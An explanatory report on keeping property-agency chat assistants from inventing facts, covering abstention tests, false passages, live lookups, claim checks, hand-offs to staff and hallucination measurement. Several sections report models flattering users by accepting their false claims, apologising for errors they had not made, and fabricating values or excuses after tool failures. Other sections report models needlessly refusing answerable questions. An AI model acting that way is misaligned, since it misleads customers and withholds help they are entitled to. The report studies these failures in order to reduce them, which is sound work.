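The table compares the tests on questions for which the supplied passages lacked the answer.

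| Test | Instruction | Passages | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasolino, one small model | Only from the passages | Unrelated | 100% |
| Setiawan, three small models | Only from the passages, otherwise abstain | Related | 99–100% |
| Thakur and colleagues, six open models | Only from the passage | Best match found | 93–99% |
| Thakur and colleagues, 27 models | Passages or own knowledge | Five best matches | 13–88% |
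| Miao and colleagues, 13 models | Many rules at once | Related but insufficient | 7–43% |

The wording of the restriction seems to matter more than how closely related the passages are, because Setiawan's models declined nearly everything even when given related passages. The low figures in the last row are probably due partly to the crowded prompts and partly to the open-ended questions, since a model asked for a summary can always summarise something. These explanations are tentative because the tests use different models and judges. None of the tests includes the leading models of late 2026.

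### Near matches from the wrong street

A model that correctly declines to answer after one search can still answer wrongly if it's allowed to search again. Thakur and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature added to Minecraft after the cutoff date of the wiki pages. With no passages, the model invented three types. With one search, it responded that the passages didn't contain the answer. When it could search again, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

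A model that can't find 12 Quay Road might answer using information about 12 Quay Street. When models could search again, they correctly declined to answer significantly less often in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely rose. Supplying ten passages instead of five also lowered the average rate of correctly declining, from 56.8% to 51.7% across the 11 models tested. More material probably means more near matches, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

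The type of search affects how easily a model recognizes that the documents don't contain an answer. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 400 questions from each of three question sets, removed the passages that supported the answers, and let a model search the rest repeatedly. The model used either hybrid search or exact search, which let it require or exclude specific words and phrases. It refused 76.7% of the questions with hybrid search and 82.8% with exact search. Wrong answers that the remaining passages didn't support fell from 12.8% with hybrid search to 8.3% with exact search.

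Zeng and colleagues think this is because a failed exact search gives the model a clearer sign that the evidence is missing. If the phrase "12 Quay Road" isn't in the documents, an exact search returns nothing, while an embedding search will still return something similar, such as a passage about flats near a quay.

Keyword search had a similar effect in DeclineCraft. Compared with hybrid search, it raised correct abstention in all 12 models tested, by about five points on average, although few of the differences were statistically clear for a single model. It also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by three to six points. That loss would presumably be larger when customers write "the flats by the river" instead of an address, so keyword search suits addresses and school names better than vague descriptions.

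### A page that is wrong

Setiawan's small models almost never answered when the passages lacked the answer, but they answered more often when one passage contained a false answer. Setiawan created these false passages by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. In a passage about who sang a song, for example, Setiawan changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The model then received the altered passage along with four others that didn't contain the answer.

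Given the same instruction to abstain if the information was insufficient, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions on average, with rates from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the right answer in only 3%. Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient reduced the share answered only slightly, to 37.8%.

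The test is harsh to count all of these answers as failures, because the models had been told to rely on the passages and nothing in the other four contradicted the false one. Such a passage would even count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, since it supports a plausible answer. The mistake is expecting an instruction about missing information to protect customers from wrong information.

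Fasolino's model was also vulnerable to altered passages. Of the questions it answered correctly with three clean passages, it failed to answer 35.7% correctly when one passage was altered and 72.0% when all three were. Some of those replies were abstentions. More than half of the replies that repeated a false detail also declined to give a definite answer, so an agency that counted every "not enough information" in its logs as a safe reply would miss a false address given earlier in the same reply.

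A stale listing has the same effect as these altered passages, since it is fluent, on topic and wrong. A listing can carry a date, which may be a useful difference, but neither experiment tested whether a model would take a date into account.

If the agency leaves both last year's and this year's sheets in its collection, the passages may contradict each other. Miao and colleagues tested 309 cases of conflicting documents. GPT-4.1 pointed out the conflict in 18.5% of them and DeepSeek-R1, the best of the 13 models, in 44.3%. Explicit rules about evidence significantly improved every model, and helped much more than they did with missing information. A line such as "if two documents disagree, give both figures and their dates" is worth adding, although removing the old sheet is more dependable.

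The model's own memory is a poor check in such cases. Setiawan had the model also answer without passages and abstain if the two answers conflicted. It then answered only 13.3% of questions when given a false passage, but its answer rate with good passages fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. A model's memory of Quay Road would be an even weaker check than its memory of popular songs.

### When the customer contradicts the page

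Customers sometimes ask questions that contradict a correct document. In Perez's test with data sheets for Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, the prompt told the models to treat the sheet as their "source of truth". They could use general knowledge for anything the sheet didn't cover, but must not contradict it. The prompt also assigned a role, such as food-access analyst. The user asked two ordinary questions, then a third that assumed something false.

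The sheet for the Chicago site listed 119 shops and other places, none of them a supermarket. The user praised the easy access to supermarkets and asked whether the area would suit someone who cooks a lot. Llama 3.1 8B had already written twice that the sheet listed no supermarket, but it accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Gemma 3 12B had also read the sheet accurately, but in six of ten runs it apologised for an error it hadn't made.

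Perez gave each reply one point for rejecting the claim with evidence from the sheet and half a point for hedging or for correcting it without such evidence. Across all models, the scores came to 65% of the maximum in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi.

In Chicago, the false claim caused most of the invented details. The Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models mostly rejected it, and unsupported or false outside details made up at most 2.1% of all their claims. The Gemma 3 and Llama models mostly accepted it, and their share was 9% to 16%. In Paris, the user described a very dense central district as calm and low-density, and all of Llama 3.1 8B's invented details there came in its reply to that question.

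In the Hanoi case, the models accepted the user's false claim but invented little. The user said that hardly anyone lived in the Old Quarter, although the sheet listed 7,131 residents in 0.18 square kilometres. The sheet also included a general caution that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts. Many models applied this caution to the Old Quarter, and some described 7,131 residents as few. In Gemma 3 4B's replies to the false claim, 64% of the statements were misreadings of the sheet.

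An agency's own warnings could backfire in the same way. If an agency writes on its school page that catchment areas can change, and a customer insists that Northfield's has changed, the assistant may cite the page as confirmation. This mistake would be harder to spot than an invented school because the reply would cite a real document.

Newer models may have less of this weakness. Gemma 4 12B scored at least 22.5 out of 30 for resisting the three false claims, while Gemma 3 12B, released 15 months earlier, scored 4. Step-by-step reasoning made replies much slower without consistently improving resistance. The models were small and compressed, and there was only one false claim per city. Every model also had a role, so the experiment can't show whether the roles made them more likely to accept false claims.

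### What a strict limit costs

An assistant restricted to supplied documents has to decline to confirm true statements that the documents omit. If the agency's sheet doesn't mention Northfield Primary, the assistant must not confirm that the school is eight minutes away, even if its training text covers the school well.

Models also sometimes decline to answer when the supplied passages contain the answer. In a DeclineCraft test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, was asked which creature scares off cave spiders. It replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, although according to the first passage cave spiders "are scared of armadillos". In Setiawan's experiment, when the passages were good, adding the instruction to abstain cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. A little under half of the lost answers had been correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in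 *CalibraRL*, likewise found that Llama 3 8B had abstained on some questions it usually got right when it did answer.

The DeclineCraft results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose 20 of every 100 customers ask something that neither the documents nor the model can answer. With one search per question, and counting a partly correct answer as half right and half wrong, the published rates would give these outcomes.

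| Model | Right | Wrong or unsupported | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 56 | 26 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 25 | 16 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58 | 39 | 3 |

With reasoning on, Gemini gives about 11 more right answers and six more bad ones. An agency might accept that for questions about cafés but not about school catchments. Qwen3-Next is a worse choice than GPT-5 mini for both kinds of question, since it gives about as many right answers and many more bad ones. Some of the difference between models therefore doesn't reflect a necessary trade between caution and usefulness.

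Training a model to answer only from retrieved documents doesn't remove the tradeoff either. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, whose developers had trained it this way. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and was about as accurate on those as the base model.

The agency could write a prompt that requires documents for some questions and allows general knowledge for others. Prices, availability and catchments change, and the model has learned little about them, so a strict limit loses few correct answers there. The model could use general knowledge for a question such as "What is a service charge?", because the training text explains the term many times and the agency's documents may not explain it at all. The experiments above applied the same rule to every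 question, so the agency would have to test whether its model can apply the right rule to each kind of question.

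## What do live data and checks on the answer add?

An assistant can use a live lookup to fetch the current record instead of relying on a listing sheet that may be out of date. A check can then compare the assistant's draft with that record before the customer sees it. This check is useful even with live data, because a model can misreport a record it has just received.

### Why prices and availability need a query

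Document search finds text that resembles the question, while a database query selects records that meet stated conditions. For example, a customer might want two bedrooms near Alder Street station for under £320,000. An enthusiastic description of a £350,000 flat by the station may resemble that request more than a brief listing that meets it. A listings database keeps price, status and fees in separate fields, so a query can exclude the £350,000 flat. When a flat sells, staff change one field and every later query returns the new value.

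Yang and colleagues tested their Beijing housing adviser on 60 requests with at least three conditions each. Only 8% of the top five results from text search alone met every firm condition, compared with 95% for the full system, which collects 100 candidates by text search and then filters them with a structured query.

The exact figures deserve some caution because most of the team works for one company, Fangdongdong, and the data are private. The text-search result is also hard to reconcile with another. If 8% of 300 results were suitable, at most 24 of the 60 requests, or 40%, had a suitable home in the top five, yet the same system was scored as answering 62% of them correctly. The direction of the findings is still believable, and it agrees with the 99.3% that one model scored on LimoBench with map tools.

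Models are more likely to make errors after the lookup when the questions are harder. *ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 29,270 questions about property in eight Chinese cities. Many of the questions need both a database query and a map service. The best of four open models answered 82.6% correctly. When the models were given every intermediate step in its correct form, including the query and the map call, they averaged 88.6%, so they still got about one final answer in nine wrong. On 100 questions that kept the slang and grammatical slips of real buyers, all four models scored 70% or 71%.

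### One question, checked claim by claim

Suppose 12 Quay Road is on the market this morning, and a customer asks whether it is still for sale and what the service charge is. The assistant turns the question into a query:

`SELECT status, price, service_charge, reservation_fee, updated FROM listings WHERE address = '12 Quay Road'`

The database returns one record, and the model drafts a reply: "Yes, 12 Quay Road is for sale at £310,000. The service charge is £500 a year, and the flat has a balcony." A checking program splits the draft into claims and looks up the matching field for each.

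| Claim in the draft | Matching field in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is for sale | Status: for sale, updated 9:10 today | Pass |
| The price is £310,000 | Price: £310,000 | Pass |
| The service charge is £500 a year | Service charge: £2,400 a year | Fail |
| It has a balcony | None | Fail |

The £500 is a real figure from the record, but it is the reservation fee. A program that only searched the record for the number would pass it. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Finbot*, designed a check for this kind of error in an assistant that answers questions about payments. In their example, a customer made a $200 payment and got $50 back, and the draft gives the refund as $200. Finbot treats each claim as a record *h*, a role *r* and a value *v*, and accepts it only if

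*v* = *D*_h[π(*r*)]

Here *D*_h is the latest copy of the record and π(*r*) is the field for role *r*. For the third claim above, *v* is £500 but the service-charge field holds £2,400, so the claim fails.

Nandi and colleagues wrote 60 drafts in which a genuine value appeared in the wrong role or came from the wrong record. Checking that each value belonged to the right record caught 12 of them, and checking the role as well caught all 60. The team wrote these drafts while developing the check, so the result doesn't predict how well it would handle customers' questions.

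When a draft fails the checks, Finbot lets the model repair it once. If the repair also fails, a program builds an answer directly from the record or quotes the relevant policy. Finbot refuses if the program can do neither. In a trial on 30 new questions with Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, two labellers found no wrong answers among those released. But the checks also blocked 16 of 29 correct first drafts. Quoting the policy after a failed repair cut refusals from 13 to 4.

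The check recognises only certain ways of phrasing amounts, dates, statuses and causes. A similar program on the agency's site might catch "balcony" but miss "somewhere to sit outside". The check also depends on starting with the right record. In a simulation with eight similar payments, Nandi and colleagues found that acting on the best guess would pick the wrong payment 21% to 26% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% when the customer confirmed the choice. An agency with homes in both Quay Road and Quay Street has the same reason to ask customers which home they mean.

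A simpler design would leave the model out of the last step and print the record in a fixed sentence. Nandi and colleagues didn't test that alternative, so their results can't show whether model-written answers are worth the extra risk. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (2026), a study of contact centres, favours answers that a person has already verified. The system returns one of these word for word, asks for clarification, abstains or hands the customer to staff. Freely written answers contained unsupported material about 12% of the time even when the search had found the right evidence. Returning verified text removes that risk, though the system may still pick the answer to a different question.

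### When the query returns nothing

If the query for 12 Quay Road returns no record, the flat may have sold, the customer may have mistyped the address, or the database connection may have failed. The assistant should therefore say only that it finds no current listing at that address.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only by using a tool to look up information, such as an account balance or a flight's status, and made every lookup fail. They counted a reply as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's result couldn't support, or gave a made-up reason for not answering.

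| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error message or a timeout | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| A redacted value | 45.3% |

Some of these replies repeated a garbled or redacted value as if it were the answer, which most customers would notice. Customers would find it harder to notice when a model treats missing data as zero or "none". For example, the agency's assistant could say "there is no service charge" when the service-charge field is blank.

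The model always replied honestly when the tool's output said that it had failed, so the agency's programmers should make a broken feed return an error and not an empty list. Sethi and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. This worked far better than general permission to say "I don't know" did on obscure facts, probably because the sign of failure is in the model's input. A program can also read the status and return a fixed reply when a lookup fails.

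Errors are harder to avoid in longer tasks. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models through multi-step computer tasks with faulty tools. Between 6% and 26% of the runs ended in a confident false answer. A monitor that compared the work with the tools' actual output cut the rate from 17.3% to 10.8%.

Often only part of the answer is missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when models should hold back, accepts a reply that labels which parts the assistant couldn't verify. The Alder Street assistant could therefore give the price and add that it couldn't retrieve the service charge. If nothing meets all of a customer's conditions, the assistant could loosen one and search again, as Yang and colleagues' adviser does, provided it tells the customer which condition the new results miss.

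### PropGenie and its fallback

*PropGenie* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian property assistant that combines several kinds of lookup. The assistant has eight "agents", components that each do one narrow job, and most of them use GPT-4o. A routing agent splits the question if necessary and passes each part on.

The search agent extracts conditions such as suburb, price and number of bedrooms, fetches listings from an outside property service, ranks the top 50 and shows three. The calculation agent calculates stamp duty, land tax and mortgage repayments. It picks out the figures in the question, writes a short program from official formulas, runs it and puts the result into words. It answered $55,000 when asked about stamp duty on a first home costing $1 million in Victoria. A document agent queries a database for interest rates and searches prepared questions and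 answers for home-buying rules. Three other agents recommend loans, read developers' brochures and book meetings.

Five property experts ranked PropGenie's answers to 500 real customer questions against those of OpenAI's general model o3-mini-high and Realty AI's property chatbot Madison. The experts didn't know which system had written each answer. The table shows how often they preferred PropGenie, with its losses in brackets. The rest were ties.

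| Type of question | Against o3-mini-high | Against Madison |
|---|---|---|
| Search and recommendation | 80.7% (19.3%) | 86.7% (11.1%) |
| Calculation | 82.2% (12.2%) | 70.0% (27.8%) |
| Rules, rates and building projects | 43.3% (46.7%) | 78.3% (20.0%) |
| Booking and similar tasks | 56.7% (13.3%) | 66.7% (16.6%) |
| Open conversation | 0% (53.3%) | 36.7% (6.6%) |

PropGenie did best where it had listings or a formula that the general model, o3-mini-high, lacked. It had no advantage on home-buying rules, which are widely available online. The comparison can't separate the effect of PropGenie's eight agents from the effect of its data, because o3-mini-high didn't have the same listings and tools.

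Expert preference also doesn't measure accuracy. When asked the price of one apartment in a Melbourne development, PropGenie gave $605,000, while the other two replied that they couldn't find it. An expert would naturally rank the answer with a figure first, but the other replies were honest. PropGenie gets such prices from brochures, so they can still be out of date if nobody has updated the brochure. In a separate evaluation, GPT-5 graded PropGenie's calculations between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, the lowest of any type, although the experts had clearly preferred them to o3-mini-high's.

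The eighth agent, "ChatAgent", supplies a default reply when a specialist agent produces no valid response, and it answers open-ended questions from the language model's "inherent knowledge". This brings back the risk of invented answers that the other seven agents guard against. If a search for schools near Alder Street failed and the question passed to such an agent, it could invent an Alder Street Primary and present it to the customer in the same chat window and tone as a real listing.

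Open conversation made up 2,324 of the 6,398 logged questions in the larger evaluation, or 36%, and one example was a question about how living in Sydney differs from living in Melbourne. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the fallback invents local facts. An agency could keep a fallback for greetings and general explanations but block any of its replies that name a school, a price or an address.

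### Five per cent wrong in production

Checks have also caught errors at REA Group, a large property business that runs the Australian site realestate.com.au. Its engineer Yicheng Guo described the case in a June 2026 talk, *Our AI Hallucinated in Production*. The company used Google's Gemini Flash to condense each listing's description into three short "property highlights". The team had refined the prompt repeatedly and spot-checked the results before releasing the feature to a small share of users. Users then reported false details, such as a stone benchtop where the listing described a laminate one. Guo said the team later found a hallucination rate of about 5%.

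Guo didn't specify whether the 5% referred to highlights or listings. If it referred to highlights, and errors were independent, about one listing in seven had at least one error (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%).

The team built a system with three layers. First, ordinary software enforces fixed rules, such as exactly three highlights of limited length. Second, people compare highlights with the description and label each one factual or not. Third, a judge model, which the team adjusted until its decisions closely matched those labels, checks new highlights when an agent uploads a listing and returns faulty ones with feedback for another attempt. After several failures, the system shows no highlights. Guo said this is rare and happens mainly when the listing contradicts itself, such as by giving three bedrooms in the title and four in the description.

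The slides show a fall from 5% to 0%, but in speech Guo called the zero "only theoretical" and explained that users had reported no cases since the launch. The lack of reports is weak evidence because few users would notice a highlight that contradicts the full description. REA had found that only 15% of them open it. The result also depends on the judge model's accuracy.

An agency's chat assistant would be harder to protect against hallucination than REA's system, which checks a short summary against one description before anyone is waiting for it. The assistant would have to check its answer to an unpredictable question, possibly against several records, while the customer waits.

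### Listings inside general chatbots

Several property companies now say their assistants answer from listing data. Zoe, from the American rental site Zumper, uses a property's Zumper listing to answer questions about the apartment, its community and the neighbourhood, according to SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), which draws on a news report by Swartz (2026), *How AI is changing the apartment search*. When Zoe launched, Zumper promised that it could answer "virtually any renter question about a property or its neighborhood" (Inman, 2024), but a listing can't support answers to all of those questions. Zillow's AI mode uses the listing for unit details, pet policies and availability, but the wider web for questions about the neighbourhood, according to a sponsored article in Multifamily Dive.

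Companies have also begun to connect whole catalogues to general chatbots. In February 2026, Zumper released an app inside ChatGPT that supports all the site's search filters, shows local rent data and links back to the site for tours. In June, Palmquist (2026) reported in *Europe just connected listings directly to ChatGPT, Claude* that a major European network had opened its entire catalogue to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overview. These connections give a general chatbot current records it would otherwise lack. But the chatbot's developer controls the model that writes the reply, so the listing company may be unable to check the final wording the way Finbot or REA would.

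The companies promise more than the method can deliver. Apartment List's *Stop Searching, Start Finding* offers conversation "without the risk of misinformation", and RentCafe says its assistant Ren never makes up a property, a price or an amenity. Published usage figures don't test these claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported RentCafe's finding that people who use its tool are twice as likely to open a listing, which measures interest rather than accuracy.

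### Wrong records and questions with no record

Checking an answer against a record can't detect an error in the record itself. If a landlord banned dogs last month and the listing still shows them as allowed, the query will return the old policy, the assistant will draft a false answer from it, and the check will pass that answer. The agency can reduce this risk by showing the date of each field's last update and by asking staff to confirm old entries, but that work happens outside the assistant.

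Other questions can't be checked against a data field. SmarterArticles gives the example of whether an area is quiet at night. The assistant could use a map to report that the flat faces a main road, or quote a noise survey if one exists, but whether that counts as quiet depends on the customer. A claim-by-claim check has no record to compare with "it's a peaceful street", so it must either block the sentence or let it through unchecked. It is safer for the assistant to give the recorded facts and suggest an evening visit.

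### Delay and hand-offs to staff

Each lookup and check takes time. PropGenie averaged 3.6 seconds per answer overall, 4.9 for property searches and 6.9 for questions about building projects. That delay seems tolerable for someone choosing a home. Each question cost less than two US cents. Every repair adds another call to the model, so customers with the hardest questions wait longest.

When the assistant can't answer, it can pass the customer to a person. Zillow describes this arrangement for its leasing assistant, which answers on the spot when it can and otherwise hands the inquiry over for follow-up. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the choice as a comparison of costs. If an answer has a probability *q* of being wrong, an error costs *c*_w and a person's time costs *c*_l, the assistant should hand over when

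*q* × *c*_w > *c*_l

If staff time costs £4 a question and a wrong answer about a school catchment costs the customer £400, passing the question to staff is justified when the risk of error is above 1%. For a wrong opening time that costs the customer £5, the risk must be above 80%. This risk is hard to estimate because some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it. A failed lookup or check is therefore a more reliable trigger for a hand-off than the model's confidence.

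The timing of a hand-off may also matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which chats passed to staff because the question exceeded the AI's abilities did about as well as chats that people had handled from the start. When the software transferred customers because it had detected frustration, ratings fell by 0.93 points and repeat attempts rose by six percentage points. Those customers were already unhappy, so the hand-off may not have caused the drop. Still, once a query returns nothing and shows that the assistant can't help, the agency has little reason to wait until the customer is annoyed before passing the chat to staff.

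Too many hand-offs defeat the purpose of the assistant. If Finbot had sent every blocked draft to staff instead of trying a repair or a fixed answer, staff would have had to handle more than half of the questions that the model had already answered correctly.

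## How do evaluators measure invented facts in consumer advice?

To measure how often an agency's assistant still tells customers something false despite a listings feed, checks and hand-offs to staff, evaluators ask it questions whose answers they already know and grade the replies. Reading the chat logs won't show how often this happens, because a false answer about a school looks just like a true one until somebody checks it.

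### A test for the Alder Street assistant

The agency first needs a fixed set of facts. For example, it saves a copy of its listings, the school register and the station map on 1 December, and connects the assistant to that copy for the test. If 12 Quay Road sells the next day, the expected answer doesn't change. Staff should also confirm a sample of the entries by phone.

The agency then writes four types of question.

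| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How many bedrooms does 12 Quay Road have? | Two |
| Unanswerable | How many children did Northfield Primary turn away this year? | The assistant says it doesn't have that figure |
| False premise | What do flats in Tanner Court cost? | The assistant says it has no record of Tanner Court |
| Off-topic | How long should I boil spaghetti? | A polite refusal |

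Staff can take the wording of test questions from real chats, including slang and typing errors. If a false-premise question uses an invented name such as Tanner Court, they have to check that the city has no place by that name. It helps to ask each false-premise question again with a real name, as Zhu and Han did in Beijing. Staff should also disguise some off-topic questions as property questions, as in OffTopicEval.

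The form of a question can lead a model to invent facts. In *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a model that had to list between one and ten pieces of evidence made up 7.4 on average. When the prompt also offered a way to abstain, the model listed none in 49 of 50 runs. Customers ask for things like "three schools near the flat", so the test can include such requests, but the agency should report those results separately.

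### Whole conversations

Evaluators should put each question to the assistant customers use, with the same model, system prompt and tools. They should also ask some questions late in a conversation, because a model may reject a false claim in the first message but accept it in the fifth. Conversations are hard to repeat exactly, but two benchmarks offer workarounds.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) save a conversation just before a risky moment and ask each model for the next step. Their tests cover AI agents that do office and web tasks. In one, an agent is talking to a colleague about deleting code repositories when a question comes up that its instructions and files don't cover. The agent answers "1-2 weeks" without any basis. The Alder Street agency could save a chat in which the customer has asked two ordinary questions and is about to mention Tanner Court, then run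 it with several prompts. The drawback is that the earlier replies in the saved chat come from only one version of the assistant.

Alternatively, a second model can play the customer. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 806 tasks in six fields, one of which is customer service. The simulated customer follows a card that describes its needs and manner, which the assistant never sees. In most fields, including customer service, every simulated customer continues from the same first question and reply. A neutral customer with no card provides a comparison.

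Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average across five fields, but Gemini 3.8 scored higher in customer service, with 94% against 86%. The customer-service score measures whether the assistant completed the task within the company's policy, so it doesn't count invented facts. Still, the difference suggests that an agency should test models on its own kind of work.

Deng and colleagues also check that the simulated customer keeps to the facts of the case, and an agency should do the same. If the simulated customer wrongly says that 12 Quay Road has three bedrooms, an answerable question becomes a false-premise question, and the grader will score it under the wrong category.

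### From replies to labelled claims

A reply can contain several claims, so the grader separates them and compares each with the saved records. Suppose a customer asks what 12 Quay Road offers a family, and the assistant replies: "Northfield Primary is eight minutes' walk away and takes children from Quay Road. Hillside Primary is in the same district. It's a peaceful street. Shall I book a viewing?"

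| Claim | Saved records | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield is eight minutes away | The map agrees | Supported |
| Northfield takes children from Quay Road | No catchment map | Unverifiable |
| Hillside is in the same district | Hillside is in Eastbank | Contradicted |
| The street is peaceful | No record | Unverifiable |

The offer to book a viewing contains no factual claim, so it gets no label. One of the four claims contradicts the records, which gives an error rate of 25%. Counting the unverifiable claims as errors too raises the rate to 75%. The agency should publish both figures and decide before the test whether remarks like "peaceful" count as factual claims. An unverifiable claim counts as a domain hallucination if the assistant has a source limit; otherwise, someone has to check whether Northfield takes children from Quay Road.

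### Rates from 200 questions

Suppose the agency asks 200 questions and gets these results. A reply counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong.

| Type | Questions | Right response | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 100 | 82 | 8 wrong, 10 refused |
| Unanswerable | 40 | 28 | 12 invented an answer |
| False premise | 40 | 26 | 14 accepted the premise |
| Off-topic | 20 | 19 | 1 answered |

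Each rate needs its own denominator:

- wrong answers = wrong / answerable = 8/100 = 8%
- needless refusals = refused / answerable = 10/100 = 10%
- correct abstentions = abstained / unanswerable = 28/40 = 70%
- accepted false premises = accepted / false-premise = 14/40 = 35%

The "hallucination rate" of the same assistant on the same day could be any of three figures, depending on which replies are counted. On property questions, 34 of 180 replies were false (19%). Among the answerable questions that the assistant attempted, 8 of 90 replies were wrong (9%). The AA-Omniscience formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it would give 8 of 18 (44%) on the answerable questions.

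None of them predicts what customers will experience, because the agency chose how many questions of each type to ask. If 90% of customers' property questions are answerable, 8% are unanswerable and 2% rest on a false premise, the expected share of false replies is

0.90 × 8% + 0.08 × 30% + 0.02 × 35% = 10.3%

The agency should always report errors and refusals together. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. But Llama hallucinated less, on 30.0% compared with Gemma's 58.7%, because it abstained far more often. Caution can also make a model less useful. In the same test, GPT-5 mini declined about half of the questions.

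*Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses another pair of measures. Refusal recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and refusal precision is the share of refused questions that are unanswerable. False-premise questions count as unanswerable. For the made-up set, recall is 54/80, or 68%, and precision is 54/64, or 84%. An assistant that refused all 180 property questions would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 80/180, or 44%.

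Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The agency could give 10 points to a false statement about a catchment area or availability, 5 to one about a price or fee and 1 to anything else, then divide the total by the number of property questions. If the 34 false replies include 4 of the most serious kind and 10 about money, the score is (40 + 50 + 20)/180, or 0.61 points per question. Another prompt might produce more false replies but do less harm. With 40 false replies, including 1 of the most serious kind and 5 about money, it would score (10 + 25 + 34)/180, or 0.38. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the agency should set them before it sees any results.

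### What a low error rate can hide

Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and a reply about a flat contains eight claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that the reply has at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Errors tend to cluster, because an assistant that looks up the wrong flat will get its price, size and fees wrong. The chance that a reply contains at least one error would then be below 34%, though some replies would contain many more errors than others.

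A test that finds no errors can also mislead. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent trials is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of about 3% is still just plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. A common rule of thumb puts this upper limit at 3/*n* for *n* error-free trials. The agency would need about 300 error-free trials to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

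The rates for the smaller groups are also rough. With 14 accepted premises out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so the agency couldn't tell this assistant from one that accepts a quarter of them. Several questions from the same chat add less information than the same number from separate chats, because a misunderstanding early in a chat can spoil every later answer. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested their housing adviser on 300 question-and-answer pairs from 100 consultations.

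### When a model does the grading

Splitting and checking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a judge model. Suppose the judge catches 95% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If 3% of the answers are really false, the judge reports

0.03 × 95% + 0.97 × 2% = 4.8%

Out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags about 48, of which 29 are false and 19 are sound. The reported error rate is therefore about 4.8% when the true rate is 3%, even though the judge is right about nearly every answer. The reported rate also understates progress, because if the agency halves its true error rate to 1.5%, the reported rate falls by less than a third, to 3.4%.

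Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to reverse the calculation. Written in terms of errors, with *c* for the share of false answers that the judge catches and *f* for the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, their formula is

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here that gives (4.8% − 2%) / (95% − 2%), or 3%. This judge reports too many errors when the true rate is below about 29% and too few when the rate is above that.

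The agency has to estimate *c* and *f* by having people label some of the answers the judge graded, and those estimates are uncertain too. Suppose the judge flags 48 of 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 false and 100 sound answers to measure its mistakes. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend then runs from 0% to about 6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from *f*, because sound answers are so common that a small change in *f* adds or removes many flags. With 1,000 labelled sound answers instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 4.9%. An agency with a fairly accurate assistant should therefore spend most of its labelling time on sound answers.

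A judge also needs the right evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this on 166 answers by varying whether the judge saw the question, the source text and a set of explicit requirements. The share of errors caught rose by 32 percentage points, entirely because the judge saw the source text. The requirements did the most to reduce false alarms. In the Alder Street test, the judge would therefore need the saved listing and map along with the reply.

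In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a biography of himself, a software researcher who isn't widely known, and used his first-hand knowledge to mark every false statement. Thirteen models made no errors. Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards, and gpt-oss-20b made the most, with at least ten. These counts aren't adjusted for length, and gpt-oss-20b's biography, the longest, was eight times as long as the shortest, an error-free one by GPT-5 nano.

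Monperrus then gave five judge models a list of all the false statements he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography. He scored the judges by F1, which here combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of errors caught. GPT-4o mini scored 0.29 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93, although Gemini's own biography of him had four errors. A judge that works from such a list can't detect an error that isn't on it. The agency could likewise ask someone who has lived near Alder Street for years to read the replies about that district, and use the judge only to check for errors that person has already found.

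### Two tests on customer-service bots

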